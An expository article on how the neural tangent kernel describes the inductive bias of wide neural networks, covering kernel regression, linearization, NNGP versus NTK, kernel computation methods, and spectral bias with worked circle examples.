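# Inductive bias in wide neural networks as studied through kernels

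## Inductive bias and the kernel approximation of a wide network

The inductive bias of a learning method is whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Any method that predicts beyond its examples must have one, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine the function's value at other inputs. This bias is hard to state for an artificial neural network, which computes a function $f(x;\theta)$ by passing an input $x$ through successive layers of simple units. Its parameters $\theta$, chiefly the weights on the connections between units, often outnumber the training examples. When they do, many settings of the weights fit the data. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the training error, ends at one of these settings. In *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, Bietti and Mairal (2019)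 therefore treat the optimization method as crucial to which function the network learns.

The width of a network is the number of units in each of its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. As the width grows without limit, and under some important conditions, training turns into kernel regression, an older and simpler method whose inductive bias can be described exactly by a closed formula.

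### Two functions through the same points

Let each input be an angle $\varphi$ on a circle, and let the training data be two points, with label 1 at 0° and label 0 at 90°. Both $\cos\varphi$ and $\cos 3\varphi$ fit these points, since $\cos 270° = 0$, as do many other functions, including every mixture $a\cos\varphi + b\cos 3\varphi$ with $a+b=1$. At 60°, $\cos\varphi$ gives 0.5 and $\cos 3\varphi$ gives −1, and the data give no reason to prefer either value. A learner that returns $\cos\varphi$ has a bias towards functions that vary slowly around the circle, while one that returns $\cos 3\varphi$ has a different bias and equally low training error.

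### Kernel regression and the RKHS norm

A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a symmetric, positive-semidefinite function that a learner uses to measure how similar two inputs are. Positive-semidefinite means that, for any list of inputs, the matrix of pairwise values has no negative eigenvalue. Equivalently, $k(x,x')$ is the inner product of feature vectors computed from the two inputs.

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the $n$ training inputs, $f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i k(x,x_i)$. Sums of this form over any finite set of points, together with their limits, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The kernel also assigns each such function a size, the RKHS norm, given by

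$$\|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

Kernel ridge regression looks for the function that minimizes $\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2$, where the $y_i$ are the labels and the ridge $\lambda$ sets the price of a large norm. The solution is

$$\hat f(x)=k(x,X)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs, $k(x,X)$ for the row of similarities between $x$ and each of them, and $K$ for the $n\times n$ matrix of their similarities to one another. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the formula becomes $k(x,X)K^{-1}y$, provided $K$ is invertible, and the function passes through every training point.

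Of all the functions in the RKHS that fit the training data, $\sum_i\alpha_i k(\cdot,x_i)$ with $\alpha=K^{-1}y$ has the least norm. This follows from the reproducing property, $f(x)=\langle f,k(\cdot,x)\rangle$, which holds for every $f$ in the space. Any function that fits the data can be split into a combination of $k(\cdot,x_1),\dots,k(\cdot,x_n)$ and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the remainder is zero at every training input, so removing it leaves the fit unchanged and, by Pythagoras's theorem, lowers the norm unless the remainder was already zero. The remaining function has the form $\sum_i\alpha_i k(\cdot,x_i)$, and only $\alpha=K^{-1}y$ fits the labels. Its squared norm is $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$.

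So the norm ranks the candidates, and the kernel alone determines the inductive bias of ridgeless regression. The ranking is easiest to see when the kernel is a sum $\sum_i\mu_i\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')$ over independent basic functions $\phi_i$ with positive weights $\mu_i$. A function $\sum_i a_i\phi_i$ then has squared norm $\sum_i a_i^2/\mu_i$, so a coefficient of a given size adds more to the norm when its weight is small. Bietti and Mairal describe the RKHS of a two-layer network using this form of the norm.

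On the circle, the kernel $k(\varphi,\varphi')=\cos(\varphi-\varphi')+\tfrac19\cos 3(\varphi-\varphi')$ gives weight 1 to $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ and weight 1/9 to $\cos3\varphi$ and $\sin3\varphi$. The squared norm of $\cos\varphi$ is 1 and that of $\cos3\varphi$ is 9. The matrix $K$ for the two training points is $\tfrac{10}{9}I$, and the formula gives $0.9\cos\varphi+0.1\cos3\varphi$, whose squared norm, 0.9, is lower than that of either pure function. Its prediction at 60° is 0.35. The weights therefore determine how much of each candidate the regression solution contains. Lowering the second weight to 1/100 raises the share of $\cos\varphi$ to about 0.99, and swapping the two original weights gives $0.1\cos\varphi+0.9\cos3\varphi$ from the same data.

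### Linearizing a network

A network has no kernel on its face. It acquires one when its weights stay close enough to their random starting values $\theta_0$ for a first-order Taylor expansion to hold:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though it is still a nonlinear function of the input. It amounts to linear regression on a long feature vector, the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which records how the output at $x$ responds to each weight. The inner product of two such vectors is a kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it under that name, usually shortened to NTK:

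$$\hat\Theta_t(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_t).$$

Here $\hat{\Theta}_t$ is the empirical NTK of a finite network at training time $t$, and it depends on the random initial weights. The symbol $\Theta$ denotes the infinite-width limit.

The NTK matters because it governs training even before anyone linearizes. Suppose gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and very small steps reduces the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. By the chain rule the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate

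$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_i\hat\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f_t(x_i)-y_i\bigr).$$

An error at training input $x_i$ thus changes the prediction at $x$ at a rate proportional to the kernel between them. The equation holds for a differentiable network of any width, but it is intractable in general because $\hat\Theta_t$ changes as the weights change. In the linearized network the gradients are constant, so $\hat\Theta_0$ replaces $\hat\Theta_t$ and the equation has an explicit solution, in which the training error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$.

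Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, followed the same process in the space of weights. In the linearized network, every gradient step adds a linear combination of the vectors $\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)$, so the total displacement $\theta-\theta_0$ stays within their span. Of all displacements that fit the data, the one in that span is the shortest. The RKHS norm of a function under $\hat\Theta_0$ is the length of the shortest weight displacement that adds this function to the network's output, so gradient descent on the linearized network fits the data with the change in output that has the smallest RKHS norm.

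### Why width freezes the kernel

Whether a real network behaves like its linearization depends on how far its weights travel. The scaling is easiest to follow in a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, the nonlinearity that each unit applies, and all the weights $v_j$ and $w_j$ start as independent standard Gaussian draws. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight carries the factor $1/\sqrt m$. Multiplying the gradients at two inputs and summing gives

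$$\hat\Theta(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')+\frac{x\cdot x'}{m}\sum_j v_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x').$$

Both sums are averages over $m$ independent units, so by the law of large numbers they approach fixed values as $m$ grows, with random deviations of order $1/\sqrt m$. Two very wide networks with different random weights therefore start with nearly the same kernel.

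Because the kernel is of order one, training brings the errors close to zero in a time that does not grow with $m$. During that time, each unit's weights move at a speed proportional to their own gradient, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so they travel a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$. This movement changes the output by the distance times the gradient, which is of order $1/m$. The changes from all $m$ units add up to order one because all the units move in directions that reduce the same errors. With 10,000 units, and ignoring constants, each unit's weights move by about a hundredth of their starting size and change the output by about a ten-thousandth, which is enough in total to fit the labels.

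The effect on the kernel is much weaker. Each of its $m$ terms has size $1/m$ and changes by a fraction of order $1/\sqrt m$, so the kernel as a whole changes by at most that fraction. For the ReLU activation, $\sigma(u)=\max(0,u)$, the slope jumps at zero, so the bound must also account for the units that cross zero at a given input. These make up a fraction of order $1/\sqrt m$ of all units, so the bound has the same order. As the width goes to infinity, the change in the kernel goes to zero, but the output still changes enough to fit the labels.

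Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activations, taking the layer widths to infinity one after another. Lee and colleagues sharpened the result for hidden layers that share one width $n$ and grow together. Throughout training, with probability close to one, the network's output differs from that of its linearization by order $1/\sqrt n$, the kernel changes by the same order, and the distance of the weight vector from its initial value stays of order one.

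They measured this scaling in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for $2^{17}$ steps on 128 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The relative change fell as $1/\sqrt n$ in the input and output weights and as $1/n$ in the weights between hidden layers. Both rates are consistent with the weights moving a distance of order one, since $n$ weights of ordinary size form a vector of length about $\sqrt n$, and $n^2$ weights form one of length about $n$. The kernel's change was closer to $1/n$ than to the proven bound. At initialization, a finite network's kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by about $1/\sqrt n$, which is more than it changes during training. Accordingly, the same group found that the empirical NTK predicted the course of training better than the infinite-width NTK did. Jacot and colleagues found that over 200 training steps, the kernel of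 a width-500 network visibly grew in size, while the kernel of a width-10,000 network stayed almost fixed.

### What the equivalence requires

The kernel approximation depends on the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum as well as on the width. If the factor were $1/m$, each unit would have to move an order-one distance to change the output by an order-one amount, and the kernel would change too, however wide the network. Most software omits the explicit factor and draws the initial weights with variance inversely proportional to the width, which gives the same starting function. Lee and colleagues show that linearization still holds under this convention, provided the learning rate is inversely proportional to the width. Jacot and colleagues note that a learning rate of 1.0 under their scaling gives behaviour similar to 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100.

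The learning rate must also be small. For squared loss, the theorem of Lee and colleagues covers learning rates below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel matrix on the training inputs. The theorem requires $\lambda_{\min}$ to be positive, because otherwise there are labels the kernel cannot fit. Jacot and colleagues proved that $\lambda_{\min}$ is positive when the inputs are distinct points on a sphere, the activation is non-polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer.

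The regression formula for the end of training depends on squared loss. Linearization also works for other losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Under cross-entropy, however, some outputs keep growing throughout training, so there is no final interpolating function to compare. Lee and colleagues found that the linearized and actual networks diverged late in training if they had already separated earlier. The limit also assumes that the dataset stays fixed as the width grows. At a given width, they found that the approximation error rose with the number of examples, so a network wide enough for the approximation to hold on 128 images may not be wide enough for a million.

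### The random initial function

When all of this holds and training runs to the end, the network's output is

$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}y+\Bigl[f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Bigr],$$

where $f_0$ is the function that the network computed before training. The first term is ridgeless kernel regression on the labels. The bracket is whatever remains of the random starting function after training has removed the part that it can infer from the training points. It vanishes at the training inputs and in general nowhere else. Averaged over many random initializations it is zero, so kernel regression describes the mean prediction of an ensemble, and a single network deviates from that mean by a random amount.

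The deviation can be large. In the circle example, suppose the untrained network computes $0.5(\sin\varphi+\sin3\varphi)$. That function is zero at both 0° and 90°, so it adds nothing to the training errors, and training leaves it in place. The prediction at 60° is then about 0.78, where kernel regression gives 0.35. Strictly, then, the inductive bias of a single wide network favours functions close to its own random initial function, with distance measured by the NTK's norm. A comparison of one trained network with its kernel needs to either include the bracket or cancel it, for instance by training the difference $f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)$ instead of $f(x;\theta)$.

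### Two kernels with different origins

The distribution of that starting function has its own kernel, which is the older of the two. In the one-layer network above, the untrained output is a sum of $m$ independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as $m$ grows. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. If its mean is zero, its covariance between inputs, $\mathcal K(x,x')=\mathbb E[f_0(x)f_0(x')]$, determines it completely. Neal derived the result for one hidden layer in a technical report (1994) and developed it into a chapter of *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996); later papers cite either one. Neal showed that the limit exists but did not calculate the covariance, which Williams did for certain activation functions and weight distributions in *Computing with Infinite Networks*.

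Two decades later, *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to deep networks. It took each layer to infinite width before turning to the next, so that the next layer's inputs were already Gaussian, and named the limit the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP. In a real network, however, all the layers have finite width at once, and no layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved that the limit also holds when any fixed number of hidden layers grow simultaneously, even at different rates, provided the size of the activation stays below some linear function of its input.

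The NNGP kernel $\mathcal K$ also yields predictions if one treats the random initial function as a prior and updates it on the labels by Bayes' rule. The average prediction is then $\mathcal K(x,X)(\mathcal K+\sigma_\epsilon^2I)^{-1}y$, where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the assumed variance of the label noise. This is kernel ridge regression with the noise variance as the ridge.

The formula for $\hat\Theta$ shows how the two kernels are related. Its first sum comes from the output weights $v_j$ and converges to $\mathcal K$. The second comes from the weights $w_j$ inside the network. Training only the last layer removes the second sum, so the NNGP kernel also describes this kind of training, and the trained networks are draws from the Bayesian posterior. Training all the layers requires the NTK. Lee and colleagues point out that the functions gradient descent then produces still form a Gaussian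 process, with a mean that depends on $\Theta$ and a spread that depends on both kernels, but this process is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

They checked the difference on 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192, trained on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the NTK formulas throughout training, while the NNGP prediction was similar but noticeably inaccurate. An argument about what gradient descent learns in a fully trained wide network needs $\Theta$ rather than $\mathcal K$, which describes the functions that random weights produce.

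Practical networks often leave this regime. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the fixed-kernel limit as one in which a network's features change little during training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that trained networks acquire structured internal representations. The kernel is therefore a reference point, and researchers have to test whether a particular trained network follows it.

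## Computing a network's kernel and the functions it favours

The infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the scale of its initial weights. A short recursion computes the kernel layer by layer. Given a distribution of inputs, the kernel splits into eigenfunctions, each of which the network learns at its own speed. For a ReLU network with inputs on a circle, both calculations are short enough to do by hand.

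### The recursion

For every pair of inputs, the recursion tracks the NNGP kernel $\mathcal K$ and the NTK $\Theta$. It starts at the first layer's pre-activations, the weighted sums $w\cdot x$ that enter the activation function. When $w$ has standard Gaussian entries, the covariance of $w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x'$ is $x\cdot x'$. The gradient of $w\cdot x$ with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the tangent kernel there is $x\cdot x'$ as well:

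$$\mathcal K^0(x,x')=\Theta^0(x,x')=x\cdot x'.$$

Each hidden layer $l=1,\dots,L$ then updates both kernels:

$$\mathcal K^l(x,x')=c\,\mathbb E[\sigma(a)\sigma(b)],$$

$$\Theta^l(x,x')=\mathcal K^l(x,x')+\Theta^{l-1}(x,x')\cdot c\,\mathbb E[\sigma'(a)\sigma'(b)].$$

Here $(a,b)$ is a pair of Gaussian variables with mean zero, variances $\mathcal K^{l-1}(x,x)$ and $\mathcal K^{l-1}(x',x')$, and covariance $\mathcal K^{l-1}(x,x')$. The constant $c$ sets the scale of the weights. After the last hidden layer, $\mathcal K^L$ is the network's NNGP kernel and $\Theta^L$ is its NTK.

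The first update holds because the pre-activations of a wide layer are Gaussian, so the covariance one layer up is an average over a Gaussian pair. In the second update, the term $\mathcal K^l$ comes from the newest weights, whose gradients are the activations they multiply. Earlier weights affect the output only through the activation function, which multiplies their contribution $\Theta^{l-1}$ by the average product of its slopes. Any biases add their variance to both kernels at each step.

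For ReLU the two averages have closed forms. Bietti and Mairal set $c=2$, which makes up for the half of its inputs that ReLU sends to zero, and write the averages with two functions of the cosine $u$ between the inputs:

$$\kappa_0(u)=\frac{\pi-\arccos u}{\pi},\qquad \kappa_1(u)=\frac{u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}}{\pi}.$$

The first has a simple meaning. Two inputs at angle $\theta$ fall on opposite sides of a random unit's switching boundary with probability $\theta/\pi$, and $\kappa_0=1-\theta/\pi$ is the probability that the unit is on for both or off for both. For inputs of length one, $\mathcal K^l(x,x)$ stays at 1 in every layer, and the recursion shrinks to

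$$u_l=\kappa_1(u_{l-1}),\qquad \Theta^l=u_l+\Theta^{l-1}\kappa_0(u_{l-1}),$$

starting from $u_0=\Theta^0=x\cdot x'$.

One step gives the NTK of a two-layer network, which has a single hidden layer followed by an output layer:

$$\Theta=u\,\kappa_0(u)+\kappa_1(u)=\frac{2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta+\sin\theta}{\pi}.$$

The term $u\kappa_0$ comes from the hidden weights and $\kappa_1$ from the output weights. The kernel equals 2 for identical inputs, 0.32 for inputs at 90° and 0 for inputs at 180°. Adding a second hidden layer raises the value for identical inputs to 3 and the value at 90° to 0.69.

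The formula is enough to solve the two-point problem of the previous section, with label 1 at 0° and label 0 at 90°. The kernel matrix has 2 on its diagonal and 0.318 elsewhere, which gives regression weights of 0.513 and −0.082. The kernel values between 60° and the two training points are 0.942 and 1.603, so the prediction at 60° is $0.513\times0.942-0.082\times1.603\approx0.35$. This is much closer to the value of $\cos\varphi$ there, 0.5, than to that of $\cos3\varphi$, −1.

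### Formula, library or empirical kernel

The closed form is enough for theory and for fully connected ReLU networks. Evaluating it takes a few operations per layer for each pair of inputs, regardless of the network's width. The results for $N$ inputs form an $N\times N$ matrix, which must be stored. With 50,000 training images, this matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

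Other architectures need other recursions. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Neural Tangents* that deriving one by hand could take experienced researchers weeks or months. The paper introduced a software library of the same name. The user describes a network as a stack of layers, and the library translates each layer into an operation on the two kernels. Computing the NTK already involves computing the NNGP kernel, so the library provides both without extra computation. It raises an error if an activation function doesn't follow a dense or convolutional layer, because the pre-activations might then not be Gaussian. When an activation function has no closed-form average, the library can average the kernels of many random finite networks.

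Convolution greatly increases the computation needed. A fully connected layer needs on the order of $N^2$ operations. A convolutional layer acting on images of $d$ pixels needs $N^2d$ without pooling (averaging over positions) and $N^2d^2$ with it, because pooling requires a calculation for every pair of positions in every pair of images. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 1,024, so a layer in a network with pooling needs about a million times as many operations as a fully connected one. Computing the matrix can then take much longer than solving the regression equations with it, which Novak and colleagues report doing for 45,000 images in under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

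To study a particular network, a researcher needs its empirical NTK, because the infinite-width kernel doesn't describe any one network. The obvious way to compute it is to take the gradient of every output with respect to every weight, then take the inner products of those gradients. For a classifier with 1,000 outputs and ten million weights, this produces ten billion derivatives for a single image, which fill 40 gigabytes at four bytes each.

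Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, analysed how much computation this requires and proposed two methods that need less. The first multiplies the kernel by a vector without storing the gradients. Each product takes one backward and one forward pass of differentiation, and repeating it for each output gives the whole kernel. The second, called structured derivatives, uses repetition in the gradients. When a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a $W\times W$ weight matrix, the derivatives of its $W$ outputs are $W$ copies of $h$ padded with zeros. The layer's contribution to the kernel therefore factors into $h\cdot h'$ times a product of much smaller matrices.

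The table gives the leading terms for a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers of width $W$ and $O$ outputs, where $O$ is smaller than $W$. The memory figures exclude the network's weights. The last column gives the time for $N=1{,}000$, $O=10$, $L=3$ and $W=1{,}000$, ignoring constants.

| Method | Time | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width formula | $N^2L$ | $N^2$ | $3\times10^6$ |
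| Empirical NTK, full gradients | $N^2O^2LW^2$ | $N^2O^2+NOW^2$ | $3\times10^{14}$ |
| Empirical NTK, vector products | $N^2OLW^2$ | $N^2O^2+NOW^2$ | $3\times10^{13}$ |
| Empirical NTK, structured derivatives | $NOLW^2+N^2O^2LW$ | $N^2O^2+N(O+L)W$ | $3\times10^{11}$ |

In their tests on fully connected networks, structured derivatives could handle widths up to eight times larger than the other methods could before memory ran out. Vector products were the best choice for a single pair of inputs. On large image classifiers, usually only structured derivatives could compute the full 1,000 by 1,000 block of kernel values for a pair of images. Earlier researchers had avoided that computation by using the kernel of one output, or of the sum of all outputs, which is different and less informative. An approximation can still be sound in wide networks. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical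 Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) proves that the error of a substitute requiring less computation shrinks as one over the square root of the width, both in the kernel and in the regression predictions made with it.

### Eigenfunctions and the data distribution

The kernel alone doesn't determine what a network learns quickly. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution from which the inputs come. An eigenfunction $\phi_i$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ satisfies

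$$\int\Theta(x,s)\,\phi_i(s)\,d\rho(s)=\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

Averaging an eigenfunction $\phi_i$ over the data distribution $\rho$, weighted by the kernel, gives $\lambda_i\phi_i$. The eigenfunctions are orthonormal under $\rho$. Under mild conditions the kernel equals $\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')$, so the eigenvalues determine the weights in the RKHS norm.

Because $\rho$ appears in the integral, the same network has different eigenfunctions on photographs and on random noise. Nobody has a formula for $\rho$ for real data, so researchers compute the kernel matrix on a sample of $n$ inputs and divide it by $n$. Its eigenvalues estimate the leading $\lambda_i$, and its eigenvectors, suitably scaled, estimate the values of $\phi_i$ at the sampled inputs. Researchers then use the definition again to extend an estimated eigenfunction to a new input $x$: $\phi_i(x)\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda_i}\sum_j\Theta(x,x_j)\phi_i(x_j)$.

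Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, computed kernel eigenvalues on batches of 2,000 images. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST and a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In both cases, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, which formed a long tail of small values.

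### Why large eigenvalues mean fast learning

Suppose the labels come from a target function $f^*$, and gradient descent with very small steps lowers the average loss $\frac1{2n}\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. Let $r_t=f_t-f^*$ be the error at every possible input, including those outside the training set. With a fixed kernel, the training equation of the previous section becomes

$$\frac{dr_t(x)}{dt}=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j}\Theta(x,x_j)\,r_t(x_j)\;\longrightarrow\;-\eta\int\Theta(x,s)\,r_t(s)\,d\rho(s)$$

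as the number of examples grows. Now write the error as a combination of eigenfunctions, $r_t=\sum_i c_i(t)\phi_i$. The integral multiplies each $\phi_i$ by $\lambda_i$ and doesn't mix it with the others, so each coefficient obeys its own equation:

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt}=-\eta\lambda_i c_i,\qquad c_i(t)=c_i(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}.$$

The time needed to reduce one component of the error by a given factor is therefore proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. Summing the loss over examples instead of averaging it makes every rate $n$ times larger but doesn't change their ratios. The tendency to learn components with larger eigenvalues faster is called spectral bias. The same eigenvalues determine the RKHS norm, so the components that are slowest to learn are also those that ridgeless regression uses least.

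Researchers observed this effect in experiments before anyone derived it from the kernel. Rahaman and colleagues, in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), and Xu and colleagues, in *Frequency Principle* (2019), found that networks fit the slowly varying parts of a target early in training and the rapidly varying parts later. The effect is now called spectral bias or the frequency principle, after these papers. Both papers also offered analyses based on Fourier transforms. Unlike the kernel, these analyses did not predict how long a network would take to learn a given frequency, as Basri, Jacobs and colleagues point out in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019).

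The kernel account is also more general, because it ranks functions by eigenvalue rather than by frequency. A calculation is needed to determine whether the functions with large eigenvalues are the smooth ones.

### The unit circle in full

Let the inputs be spread evenly over the unit circle, and take the two-layer ReLU network without biases. The kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so integrating against it is a convolution, and the eigenfunctions are the Fourier functions: the constant 1 and, for each frequency $k\ge1$, the pair $\sqrt2\cos k\varphi$ and $\sqrt2\sin k\varphi$. The factor $\sqrt2$ gives them mean square one. The eigenvalue is

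$$\lambda_k=\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi\Theta(\theta)\cos k\theta\,d\theta=\frac{1}{\pi^2}\int_0^\pi\bigl[2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta+\sin\theta\bigr]\cos k\theta\,d\theta.$$

For even $k$, the two parts of the integral are

$$\int_0^\pi(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\cos k\theta\,d\theta=\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}+\frac{1}{(k-1)^2},\qquad \int_0^\pi\sin\theta\cos k\theta\,d\theta=-\frac{2}{k^2-1}.$$

For $k=1$ they are $\pi^2/4$ and 0. For odd $k$ from 3 upwards both vanish. Adding twice the first part to the second and dividing by $\pi^2$ gives

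$$\lambda_k=\begin{cases}\dfrac{2}{\pi^2}\,\dfrac{k^2+3}{(k^2-1)^2}&k\text{ even}\\[2mm] \dfrac12&k=1\\[1mm] 0&k=3,5,7,\dots\end{cases}$$

If training changes only the output weights, the kernel is $\kappa_1$. The same integrals give eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of $4/(\pi^2(k^2-1)^2)$ for even $k$, $1/4$ for $k=1$, and again zero for the higher odd frequencies. The table compares the two kernels. Learning time is the value of $\eta t$ at which a component's error has fallen to 5% of its initial size, which is $\ln 20/\lambda_k$.

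| Frequency $k$ | $\lambda_k$, all layers | Learning time | $\lambda_k$, last layer only | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.608 | 4.9 | 0.405 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 19 | 0.045 | 67 |
| 3 | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| 4 | 0.017 | 175 | 0.0018 | 1,660 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 1,410 | 0.000041 | 72,400 |

For the target $\cos\varphi+\cos4\varphi$, training has fitted about 95% of the slow wave, $\cos\varphi$, by $\eta t=6$, but about 90% of the error in the fast wave, $\cos4\varphi$, remains. Stopping there would give a function close to $\cos\varphi$. The fast wave takes 29 times as long as the slow one to fit to the same accuracy.

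At high frequencies the eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$ when all layers train and as $1/k^4$ when only the last layer trains. The difference comes from how sharply the kernel bends where two inputs coincide. The hidden weights' contribution contains $\kappa_0=1-|\theta|/\pi$, which has a corner at $\theta=0$, so its Fourier coefficients shrink only as $1/k^2$. The corner arises because a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero. In $\kappa_1$, the last layer's contribution, the corner cancels and the first derivative to jump is the third, so the coefficients shrink as $1/k^4$. Training the hidden weights multiplies the eigenvalue by $(k^2+3)/2$, which is 9.5 at frequency 4 and 51.5 at frequency 10.

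### The blind spot at odd frequencies

The error in a component with a zero eigenvalue never shrinks. This network can learn $\cos2\varphi$ and $\cos4\varphi$ but not $\cos3\varphi$, which lies between them in smoothness.

The ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an absolute value, $\sigma(u)=\tfrac12u+\tfrac12|u|$, so the network's output is the sum of a function linear in $x$ and a function that takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$. On the circle, the first contains only frequency 1 and the second contains only even frequencies. No choice of weights can therefore produce the odd frequencies from 3 upwards, so greater width and longer training don't help.

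Basri and colleagues proved this for spheres of any dimension. They also fitted a network with 2,000 hidden units and no biases to 51 points of $\cos3\varphi$. It passed through every point using only even frequencies, but was badly wrong between the points. Such a fit is possible because functions of different frequencies can take the same values on a finite set of points. For example, $\cos3\varphi$ and the even-frequency $\cos48\varphi$ are equal at 51 evenly spaced points. But the eigenvalue at such high frequencies is tiny, so on that grid gradient descent would need a few thousand times as long to fit the labels of $\cos3\varphi$ as those of $\cos\varphi$. In Basri and colleagues' gradient-descent runs, networks without biases failed to fit odd-frequency labels even at the training points.

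The blind spot also depends on the data distribution. If all the inputs lie within one half of the circle, no input has its opposite point in the data. The network can then approximate any continuous function on that half, including $\cos3\varphi$, but it repeats the function on the other half. Adding biases to the hidden units removes the blind spot on the full circle.

### Measured learning times

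Basri and colleagues tested the prediction that learning time grows as $k^2$, where $k$ is the frequency of the target function. They placed 1,001 training points uniformly on a circle, labelled them with a function of a single frequency, and counted the passes through the data needed to reduce the error to 5% of its starting value. For a two-layer network of 4,000 units, the measured exponent was 2.15 without biases, over the frequencies the network could learn, and 1.94 with biases. Both networks are close to those in the theory.

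The prediction also held where the theory gave less reason to expect it. A network with five hidden layers of only 256 units gave an exponent of 1.94, and one with ten hidden layers and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, gave 2.11. Replacing squared loss with cross-entropy in a network of the second kind gave 2.34. The lowest frequencies took slightly longer to learn than predicted, because the random initial function matters more there. All the targets were pure waves on evenly spread data, and the predicted curves had one free constant to set the overall time scale. The experiments support the predicted ratios between learning times at different frequencies under those conditions, but provide little evidence about natural data.

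A target that mixes frequencies 4 and 14 gives a looser test. The network matched the frequency-4 component after 50 passes and the whole function after about 22,000. The second count is about 440 times the first, while the eigenvalues of the two frequencies differ by a factor of only roughly 15. The two counts don't share a stated error threshold, so they are better evidence for the order of learning than for its rate.

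The same paper connects the ordering with early stopping. The researchers trained a convolutional network on MNIST after randomly changing half of the labels. Accuracy on clean test images first rose steeply, then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels. This would be expected if the true labels lie mostly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues and the noise is spread over all of them, but the experiment didn't measure either.

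### From the circle to the sphere

For inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in $p$ dimensions, the spherical harmonics take the place of sines and cosines. These are polynomials grouped by degree $k$. Degree 0 is the constant, degree 1 contains the linear functions, and higher degrees vary more rapidly over the sphere. Every kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs has the spherical harmonics as eigenfunctions, and all harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue.

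Bietti and Mairal computed how these eigenvalues behave for the two-layer ReLU network without biases. The odd degrees from 3 upwards again have eigenvalue zero. For even degrees, the NTK's eigenvalues eventually fall as $k^{-p}$, and those of the last-layer kernel $\kappa_1$ as $k^{-p-2}$. Setting $p=2$ recovers the $1/k^2$ and $1/k^4$ of the circle. In ten dimensions ($p=10$), doubling a high frequency multiplies its learning time by about $2^{10}$, or roughly 1,000. Basri and colleagues measured exponents between 2.7 and 3.1 on the ordinary sphere, where $p=3$.

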